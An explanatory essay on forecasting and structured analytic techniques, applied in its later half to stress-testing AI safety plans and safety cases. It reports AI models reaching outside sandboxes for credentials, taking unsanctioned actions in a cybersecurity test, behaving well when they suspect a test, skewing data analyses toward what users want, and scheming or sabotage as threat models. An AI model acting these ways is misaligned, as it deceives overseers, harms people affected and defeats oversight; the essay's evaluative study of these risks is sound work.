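The best evidence on how to improve probability estimates comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence agencies' research-funding body sponsored over four years. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate daily forecasts on questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's lead over a simple average of the crowd to training forecasters, placing them in teams and markets that rewarded careful thinking, grouping the best ones together, and using better formulas to combine forecasts.

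*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that the project's short training courses improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues write in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the probability course taught people to correct for biases, average their estimates when they had several, and look for reference classes (groups of similar past cases). A reference class supplies the base rate that the eight steps of ACH leave out.

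A 10% improvement in Brier score can come from a small change in a forecast. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens has a Brier score of 0.18. Saying 71.5% instead would have lowered it by 10%, to 0.162. But the training is very cheap and helps across hundreds of questions, while the half-day class in ACH produced no detectable gain in accuracy.

Working in teams helped about as much. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), an article with almost the same title as Heuer's book, analyses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Teams shared information and discussed their reasons, and they were roughly 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. The 2015 article also found that some people were consistently better forecasters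 than others, and that these people tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

The organisers scored every forecaster, so they could identify the best and put the top 2% into elite teams each year. These forecasters became more accurate the following year, whereas their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Some of the improvement may have come from having better teammates.

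These results are stronger than any for the structured techniques, because the tournaments used real questions, many people and experimental comparisons. But the participants were volunteers with above-average intelligence and political knowledge. There is also some evidence from inside the agencies. In 2018, Stastny and Lehner found that forecasts from a classified prediction market were substantially more accurate than conventional intelligence assessments of the same questions. Analysts in the market could see the combined forecast as they worked, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of learning what colleagues thought.

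### Joining forecasts to scenarios

In May 2026 RAND published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro), which proposes that analysts make forecasting part of their ordinary work. Forecasting would supplement scenario planning, red team analysis and other structured techniques rather than replace them. That makes the proposal easier for agencies to accept, but an agency could adopt it and go on using techniques that don't work.

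A separate paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman, gives a procedure:

1. Agree on the topic, the period and who will use the results.
2. Write scenarios, break them into the forces driving them and the signals each would produce, and turn the signals into forecasting questions. Keep the questions whose answers would be most informative.
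3. Arrange the questions on a map that links each one to its signal and driving force.
4. Feed the forecasts back into the scenarios as they change, and rethink the scenarios when a question resolves in a surprising way.
5. Brief officials, then repeat.

The earlier what-if analysis of Yugoslavia can show how steps 2 and 4 work. Suppose that in early 1991 an analyst gives the country a 20% chance of surviving to the end of 1992. One sign of survival would be the Croatian member taking his turn as head of the collective presidency in May. She thinks this is 90% likely if Yugoslavia is going to hold together and 50% likely if it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) If he takes his turn, the chance of survival becomes

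(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31%

and if he doesn't, it becomes

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 5%

The question is worth asking because its two answers lead to very different estimates. It would be much less useful to ask whether the republics' leaders would hold another meeting, since they would probably meet either way.

Her numbers also imply a 58% chance that he takes his turn (0.18 + 0.40). Suppose forecasters look at the question separately and give it only 30%. If she accepts their figure, her estimate of the country's survival should fall to

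0.3 × 31% + 0.7 × 5% = 13%

and if she doesn't, she has to say what the forecasters are missing. It would help to choose forecasters who hadn't written the scenario, because people who have only seen a short question about May are less exposed to the inflation that Tetlock found.

### Questions that don't resolve and hypotheses nobody listed

All of these methods depend on questions that somebody can eventually answer. The Federation of American Scientists' 2024 policy memo *Collaborative Intelligence* discusses how to turn the broad questions policymakers ask into specific, quantifiable ones. "Will the region become less stable?" can't be scored, so an analyst might instead ask, "Will the government lose a confidence vote by 31 December?" But the clearer question may leave out what the policymaker wanted to know, since a government may win every vote and still lose control of half the country.

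Some precise questions never resolve either, such as what caused the explosion on the USS Iowa.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to judge by their scores. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 0.1%, and another says 1%, ten times too high. In a year without the disaster, their Brier scores are 0.000002 and 0.0002, which both look perfect. In a year when it happens, the second forecaster scores slightly better. It would take a very long run of forecasts to show which forecaster was right, so scoring offers little help with the events that high-impact/low-probability analysis was designed for.

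Coherentizing and averaging probabilities can't add a hypothesis that is missing from the list. The memorandum Roosevelt received before Pearl Harbor named six targets, and Hawaii wasn't one of them. Even if fifty officials had given each target a probability and someone had combined their estimates this way, the result would have left out Hawaii.

Coherentization can make an incomplete list of hypotheses more misleading. An analyst might give three hypotheses 30%, 30% and 20%, leaving 20% for the chance that all three are wrong. The adjustment adds about 7 points to each, as if the missing 20% were a mistake, and this removes her doubt from the record. Adding a line for "something else" prevents this, though the unpacking effect suggests people will give such a vague label too little probability.

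### Language models running the techniques

A language model can fill in a full ACH matrix in minutes, where a person takes hours, and can redo it from scratch as often as needed. Models might also suggest hypotheses that a group has missed. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 988 cases built from research papers, company filings, accounts of computer failures and official accident reports.

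In each case they removed the conclusions and left the facts, so the model saw roughly what an investigator might have had before drawing conclusions. The model then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating, with evidence for each or a plan for testing it. The accidents and failures had already happened, and the "action" in the title is the investigation that would follow.

Every model did this both by answering directly and by choosing from a library of 12 techniques. The library included ACH, an assumptions check, what-if analysis and a premortem in which the model assumed its leading hypothesis was wrong. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings centred on about 1,500.

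The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, and the gains and losses almost exactly canceled out. The largest gain was 88 points, for Kimi K2.5, and the largest loss was 58 points, for Claude Opus 4.6. There was almost no relationship between a model's strength and its gain, although the model with the lowest rating gained the most. This gives little support to Karvetski and Mandel's suggestion that ACH might help weak analysts and distract strong ones.

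The results look more encouraging when the ratings are separated by type of case:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Hypotheses requested | Models that improved with the techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | 244 | One | 2 of 15 |
| Machine learning | 218 | One | 5 of 15 |
| Social science | 163 | One | 4 of 15 |
| Financial analysis | 114 | Several | 11 of 15 |
| Computer failures | 146 | Several | 10 of 15 |
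| Safety investigations | 103 | Several | 12 of 15 |

Most models did better with the techniques when they could submit several hypotheses, and worse when they had to choose one. The limit may explain the difference, since a technique that produces alternatives can't help much if the model has to discard all but one. But the subject could explain it equally well, because all the cases that asked for one hypothesis were scientific.

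The ratings measure how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true. Human experts ranked the models in much the same order as the judging model, but they covered only finance, social science and biomedicine, so they didn't check the safety investigations where the techniques seemed to help most. Each model picked its own combination of techniques, and Zhong and colleagues give no separate result for ACH or any other technique.

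They did notice one way the techniques could fail, which they call candidate compression. Some models worked out several plausible explanations, then left most of them out of the final answer. Similarly, the British analysts who used ACH made good judgements about the evidence, but their answers did not reflect them.

One response is to keep a person in charge of each step. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a system that breaks an argument into a claim, the evidence for it, the assumption linking the two, and any exceptions. The model can propose changes, but a person must accept them before they enter the argument. This breakdown would let a reviewer see why an item of evidence counts against a hypothesis. Vink and colleagues tried the system with four professionals and did not test whether it made their conclusions more accurate.

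A person who accepts a model's proposals may be getting her own opinion back. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models artificial data on hospital prices before and after a merger. They knew the right answer because they had built in price rises of 7% to 10% in three departments and none in the other three. They kept the data the same and varied only the request. One version asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices".

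Allen and Peterson ran each version up to 30 times per model, and repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 runs in total. The models that were most accurate with the neutral request often changed their results most when the user wanted a particular answer. When the user wanted to show no price rise, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects. They suggest that a more capable model can find more defensible ways to analyse the data and better infer what the user hopes to find. Developers have since released newer models, and a more accurate model isn't necessarily less influenced by what the user wants.

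They didn't test any structured technique, but a premortem or a what-if analysis pushes the model in much the same way, by telling it which outcome to explain. A sycophantic model may then overrate that outcome, as people do for a different reason. A long and persuasive list of causes of failure could therefore come more from the request than from flaws in the plan.

Allen and Peterson recommend running the same analysis with confirming, disconfirming and neutral requests. For a premortem, the user could open three sessions and ask the model to explain why the plan failed in the first, explain why it succeeded in the second, and assess it in the third. She would then ask for the probability of failure in each session. If the answers were 60%, 20% and 35%, the wording alone would account for a spread of 40 points, and she should put little trust in any of the three numbers. The specific faults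 the model identified could still be worth checking. This is hard to do with people because they remember the earlier versions, whereas a model in a new session does not.

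## Choosing techniques for an AI safety plan

An AI safety plan is a developer's account of how it will keep an AI system's risks acceptable, with supporting evidence. People testing such a plan face problems familiar to intelligence analysts. The developer may rely on premises it has never examined, and its evidence may fit several explanations. But the trials of structured techniques used invented tribes and torpedo plans rather than AI systems, so the case for using the techniques on AI safety plans is partly inferred. The right technique depends on what the tester wants to learn and what kind of document the plan is.

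### Frameworks, risk reports and safety cases

A safety framework is a developer's general policy that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the developer will then take. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a safety roadmap, rules for risk reports, and a section on outside review. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

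A risk report applies the policy to particular models at a particular date. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, covers how the model might cause harm, then the evidence from its training and from earlier models, and evidence about relevant abilities such as keeping secrets. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. These ratings have the same weakness that Kent found in "serious possibility", because readers can't tell from the words alone whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

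A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and the aerospace and car industries also use them. Google DeepMind published one about scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. It concluded from its tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these conditions.

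*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), by six outside reviewers, is the fullest test of that argument. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it released the model or had written it only as research.

Each technique suits a different question about these documents:

| Question about the plan | Technique | Evidence for the technique |
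|---|---|---|
| What does it depend on? | Key assumptions check | Indirect: people do check assumptions when a form tells them to |
| What explains the test results? | ACH | No gain in accuracy, but better judgement of which evidence is useful |
| How could it fail? | Premortem | One good trial on finding faults, little on results |
| Which neglected events need preparation? | What-if and high-impact/low-probability analysis | Hardly any direct trials, and a known risk of inflated probabilities |

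### What the plan depends on

In a key assumptions check, analysts list the premises behind a conclusion and test each one. This suits a safety case, which is a chain of claims. The CIA's 2009 primer gives four steps:

1. Review the current line of analysis.
2. State all the premises behind it, including those nobody has written down.
3. Challenge each premise.
4. Narrow the list to the premises that must be true for the conclusion to hold.

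The primer's example is the sniper case of October 2002, in which ten people died around Washington. Many people pictured a white man with military training, acting alone from a white van. The killers turned out to be a Black army veteran and a Black teenager in a blue car. The CIA argues that an explicit check of assumptions could have stopped investigators from narrowing the profile too early. That argument benefits from hindsight, and the assumption about military training was correct for one of the killers. A check can identify which assumptions would seriously harm the investigation if they were false, but not which ones are false. Assuming that the sniper was a man excluded few likely suspects, whereas an officer looking only for white vans would let the killers' car go.

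DeepMind's safety case relied on a high-stakes premise of this kind, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. It concluded that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The outside reviewers began by looking for counterexamples. Two incidents caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a botched software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

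The counterexamples are good but not conclusive. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that companies release huge numbers of updates, hardly any of which do this much damage. A saboteur would need to find such a damaging update and get it past the same checks. Still, the whole argument depends on this premise, so it needs better support than an analogy.

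Counting the premises is useful too. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component:

0.993⁷ = 0.95

With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole argument would be only 70%, assuming that the components are independent and the developer has no second line of argument. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and each had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 99%. A developer may therefore gain more from adding a second argument than from improving the first.

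Artner and colleagues list the key assumptions check among the most common techniques, but none of the studies they cite tests it. The best indirect evidence is from the trial of British analysts. Those with a response sheet were far more likely to test their assumptions, but their answers were no more accurate. The check is easier to justify for a safety case than for most intelligence papers, because it takes little effort and one false premise can make the argument fail.

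### What explains the test results

Risk reports rely heavily on tests, and a developer will often want to cite a result in which the model did nothing alarming. That result has at least four explanations. The model may be unable to do the harmful thing, or able but not inclined to. It may have behaved well because it recognised the test, a possibility researchers call evaluation awareness. Or the test may not have measured what its designers intended. ACH suits choosing among these explanations because the tester has to compare each result with all of them, including the unwelcome ones.

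DeepMind's outside reviewers also asked whether each body of evidence would be more expected if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, which is the question behind the likelihood ratio. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They gave no numbers in their main findings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the test results overlapped. The two reviewers who did this work said that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. Similarly, ACH made the British analysts much better at judging how useful each fact was but did not improve their answers.

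Adding up the minuses would be a mistake here. "The model recognised the test" can explain almost any good result, so it would collect few negative ratings and could rank first for that reason alone, as the imagined foreign plot did in the Tokyo example. The matrix is more useful for choosing the next test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean result has a 95% chance if the model is harmless and a 90% chance if it is harmful but recognises tests. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so another test of the same kind would add almost no evidence. If the model can't tell a new test from ordinary work, the 90% might fall to 30%, and a clean result would favour "harmless" by about 3 to 1.

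### How the plan could fail

A premortem suits a safety framework because the developer can still change the policy. The leader might announce that a year has passed and that one of the company's models has caused a disaster, even though the company followed its framework exactly. Employees know things that outsiders don't, such as which reviews people rush before a launch, but they may be reluctant to mention them when a delay would cost the company money. Klein designed the exercise for people in that position.

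The evidence for premortems is better than for the other techniques. In the trial with the torpedo fuse, premortem teams were better at finding the serious problems that had surprised the original planners. But in the largest trials, people who ran premortems did no more about their doubts than other participants, so someone at the company has to be responsible for dealing with each cause of failure. A premortem also tends to lower confidence even in a sound plan. This matters less if a developer's staff start out too optimistic. That seems likely, but confirming it would take a long record of scored risk estimates.

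The review of DeepMind's safety case included an exercise much like a premortem. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They brainstormed ways a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, then developed four of them in detail. Some harms could happen in two stages, where one model weakens the company's safety systems, either on purpose or because employees rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. Tests of the first model alone could easily miss this.

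DeepMind played a small part in the review, clarifying its main claim beforehand and getting a chance to comment on a draft. The review therefore could not bring out doubts that DeepMind employees were keeping to themselves, and no project manager went through the list afterwards to decide what to change.

### Which neglected events need preparation

High-impact/low-probability analysis suits events whose consequences nobody has worked out, such as having to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks rely on. What-if analysis suits events that the developer has ruled out. For example, the group might assume that it is next June and the developer has discovered that one of its models had been sabotaging safety research for six months. The group then has to work backwards to explain what the logs recorded, who should have read them, and who could have restricted the model once somebody became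 suspicious.

The last question may be hard to answer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses published frameworks, risk reports and laws to reconstruct how a typical developer governs its models. It identifies a named role with authority to expand a model's use temporarily before an audit, but no matching role with authority to cut it back. Companies may have privately given someone that authority, in which case the what-if group would only need to look up the name.

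This match has the weakest support of the four. Imagining an event tends to make people judge it more likely, so a developer should use these exercises to find preparations and warning signs, and estimate probabilities another way.

### Where AI differs from intelligence work

Intelligence analysts can estimate base rates by counting past coups and wars, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened, so it has no useful base rate. A record of safe releases is also weaker evidence than it seems. If every new model had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, 100 releases would still have about a 5% chance of passing safely (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). A hundred safe releases would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per release is below about 3%, and even that assumes the next model resembles the earlier ones. Borrowing cases from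 other industries, as the reviewers did with CrowdStrike, helps a little because many routes to disaster involve ordinary software updates.

The subject also changes faster. Anthropic moved to version 3.1 of its policy in April 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Its August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered that gap long for AI, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. Carlucci and colleagues describe a related problem inside companies, where engineers can upgrade a model overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old one. A safety case like DeepMind's also depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the developer is working to add because they make a product more useful. Testers should give each assumption they accept an expiry date or a cancelling event, such as the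 next upgrade.

A model might hide something from its developer, much as governments hide things from intelligence analysts. But a model may recognise the test that decides its release, whereas a government rarely knows which photograph will decide an intelligence estimate. Developers have the advantage of being able to run the same test a thousand times with small changes, which analysts can't do with a foreign government.

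AI developers also have different interests from intelligence analysts. Analysts can face political pressure, but a developer that judges its own model safe can then sell it. Developers do sometimes report findings that don't suit them, as Anthropic did when it raised its own risk rating. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the higher rating still in place, which may have been the right decision because the risk was still low. An outsider would want to know which rating would have stopped the release.

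### Methods from safety engineering

Engineers have their own procedures for finding the faults in a plan. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The analyst works through four steps:

1. Name the losses that matter, and the hazards (states of the system) that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going one way and information coming back.
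3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or end it at the wrong time.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an invented company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. One unsafe command was a shutdown order that came after the agent had done harm. This could happen without any technical mistake, for example if a warning waited in a queue or the company's approval process took too long. If an agent makes one change a minute and the monitoring takes 30 minutes to report, the agent can make 30 changes before anyone knows there is a problem.

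A premortem group would consider a slow shutdown only if someone happened to think of it, whereas STPA requires a question about timing for every command. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) likewise found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it alongside existing tests and safety frameworks.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary work can gradually weaken good safeguards. For example, a company may drop monitoring rules that never catch anything and grant more and more exceptions to its access rules. Each change is reasonable but reduces safety. Similarly, a person reviewing an agent's code may read the agent's explanation first and then check the code against it, instead of judging the code independently. FRAM assumes that nobody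 is deliberately evading the controls, so it does not cover a model that adapts its behaviour to avoid monitoring.

Reviewers of safety cases also record each objection, called a defeater, against the exact claim it threatens. An objection may suggest that the claim is false, as the CrowdStrike example does, or that the evidence doesn't support it, as evaluation awareness does. The developer can answer the objection, change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest prioritizing objections by how much damage they would do to the argument, how likely they are to be right, and how much work they would take to settle. Adding the results of a premortem to the same record would show which claims the imagined failures threaten.

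Recording objections only helps if someone addresses them. DeepMind listed several objections to its own safety case but said the case would still hold for the near future. The outside reviewers complained that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed only part of the safety case method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case during design and update it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly use tests of a finished model to argue that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and a crash-free test flight is only one part of the evidence. A company that writes its safety case after deciding to release risks "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise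 that approves whatever the company was going to do. A premortem held after the company has announced its launch date carries the same risk.

Engineers have used these methods for decades, but the applications to AI are demonstrations rather than trials. None of these applications had a comparison group that spent the same time on a premortem or on reading the plan carefully. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably find different hazards. Chang and colleagues worried about this kind of noise in structured techniques.

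The studies also come from a small group of connected researchers. Stephen Barrett led both the review of DeepMind's case and the 2025 study of confidence. Mylius worked on the confidence study, and two of the reviewers of DeepMind's case worked with Carlucci. Another reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method for building and challenging safety cases that the review applied and recommended. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

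### Who should run the exercise

Employees know most about how a plan works in practice, and outsiders have less reason to defend it, so a developer can use both. Its own staff could run the premortem, led by someone who isn't responsible for the launch, while outsiders check the assumptions and look for other explanations of the test results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also want outsiders to look for objections, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. DeepMind's reviewers advise outsiders to write their own list of risks before reading the developer's, so that they don't miss the same risks the developer missed. For much the same reason, Klein has people write alone before anyone speaks.

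Anthropic already has some of these arrangements. It gave an internal Stress-Testing Team the text it had removed from the public version of its Mythos Preview report, and METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Companies that build products on these models are in a weaker position. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but the leading developers don't currently make such cases available to customers.

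The same paper raises the problem of executives who approve a plan without understanding it, which may become more common as decisions speed up and AI systems write more of the documents. It proposes checking whether the decision-maker can explain the safety argument, predict what the system will do, and challenge and revise the reasoning. It includes tests for this, but they have not yet been tried on anyone. A simpler step would be to have the deciding executive attend the premortem.

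The six companies that signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) will soon have to choose outside testers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. Each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the agreed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish. By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

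According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the job of the internal team and the auditor is to "monitor model safety". That could mean checking whether a company follows its plan, or asking whether the plan would work if followed. An auditor who checks only whether the plan is followed could approve a company that is following a bad one. Structured techniques are mainly useful for asking whether the plan would work.

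The review of DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months, or about 78 working days in total. The same team working full time could finish in about 13 working days, so an auditor hired on 31 December could just about complete one such review before the January board meetings. That would cover only one safety case and one round of comments, and the company would have to hand over its documents at once.

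Each company also hires its own auditor, who may feel pressure to go easy on the company to win the contract again next year. The independent board committee could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor and reading the full list of objections, including the ones managers rejected.

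## A worked stress test of an AI safety plan

Suppose a small group has to test the claim that Claude Mythos 5.2 is safe to deploy because it behaved well in tests. Anthropic (2026) explains in its November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, that Mythos and the more widely available Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The test results in this example are real, but the group, its probabilities and its deadlines are invented.

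Anthropic's own argument is broader than this claim, and good behaviour in tests supports only part of it. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the earlier Mythos 5, makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

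### What the tests found

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic gave its models tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

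The figures appear to come from a test called Siren, which gives the model a routine task and puts something useful for that task outside the sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but that once outside they misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

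The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models did. AISI's figure comes from a different test, so it doesn't show how often the model was suspicious in Anthropic's sandboxes. A model may also consider that it is being tested and then reject the idea.

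### Three explanations in a matrix

The group lists three explanations for the low rate of misbehaviour:

- **Improvement:** the model has better dispositions and would behave just as well in real work.
- **Suspicion:** the model behaves well when it suspects a test, and would behave worse if it didn't.
- **Stale test:** these scenarios no longer provoke the fault in this model, perhaps because it learned from similar ones in training, but other situations still would.

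The drop from 39% to 3.1% fits all three. To see how well it fits suspicion, assume that the 96% figure also applies to the sandbox test, and that the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious. It would then have to misbehave in 78% of the remaining cases to produce the overall rate:

0.96 × 0% + 0.04 × 78% = 3.1%

The same 3.1% could come from a model that misbehaves in 3.1% of real jobs or from one that misbehaves in 78% of them. The second case is extreme, and nothing suggests that it is true.

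AISI and Anthropic already seem to have disagreed about a similar result. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported in October that newer Claude models attacked less when it replayed the scenario, and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour.

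The group fills in a matrix, with its own ratings:

| Evidence | Improvement | Suspicion | Stale test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of outside credentials or files fell from 39% to 3.1% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 voices suspicion less often but scored about the same (3.3%) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Recent models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases | 0 | 0 | −1 |
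| **Sum of negative ratings** | **0** | **−1** | **−1** |

Improvement ranks first only because ACH doesn't count the +2 for suspicion, the most informative rating in the table. The −1 for suspicion is also weak evidence. If good behaviour depended on suspicion, a less suspicious model should have misbehaved more, but Opus 5.5 differs from Mythos 5.2 in other ways too. If that rating were changed to 0, suspicion and improvement would tie. The group therefore uses the matrix only to find the diagnostic evidence, then applies Bayes' rule.

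### From ratings to probabilities

The group starts by assigning probabilities of 60% to improvement, 30% to suspicion and 10% to a stale test. It has some reason to favour improvement, because Anthropic's released models have become less likely to interpret evidence in ways that justify carrying on. Anthropic found this habit in Mythos 5 when it investigated four earlier incidents in which its models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests.

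But before those incidents came to light, the company had also announced that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to Opus 4.8's. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The group would be foolish to start with a 95% probability of improvement because of another good audit.

The group then estimates how likely the model would be to voice this much suspicion under each explanation. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test must notice tests often to get such a low score, so the group puts the likelihood at 0.7 under that explanation and 0.3 under each of the other two.

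| | Improvement | Suspicion | Stale test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of this much voiced suspicion | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Product divided by the total (0.42) | **43%** | **50%** | **7%** |

Suspicion is now slightly ahead, but the inputs are guesses, so the group tries others:

| Change | Improvement | Suspicion | Stale test |
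|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| Start at 80%, 15% and 5% | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| Start with all three equally likely | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| Voiced suspicion has likelihoods of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| Add the Opus 5.5 comparison, with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 | 48% | 44% | 8% |

The ranking changes, but suspicion never falls below 29%. The change to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 raises the most important doubt, which is that a capable model may notice tests whatever its dispositions, and an honest one will say so. If so, voiced suspicion is weak evidence that the model's good behaviour depends on suspecting a test.

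The group should count voiced suspicion as one item of evidence, even if it appears in five transcripts. Treating the transcripts as independent would multiply the odds of suspicion over improvement by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, and turn starting odds of 1 to 2 into 35 to 1. Most of that confidence would be unjustified, because all the transcripts come from one model with the same habits.

Measuring the model's internal activity could help more. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic judged evaluation awareness to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

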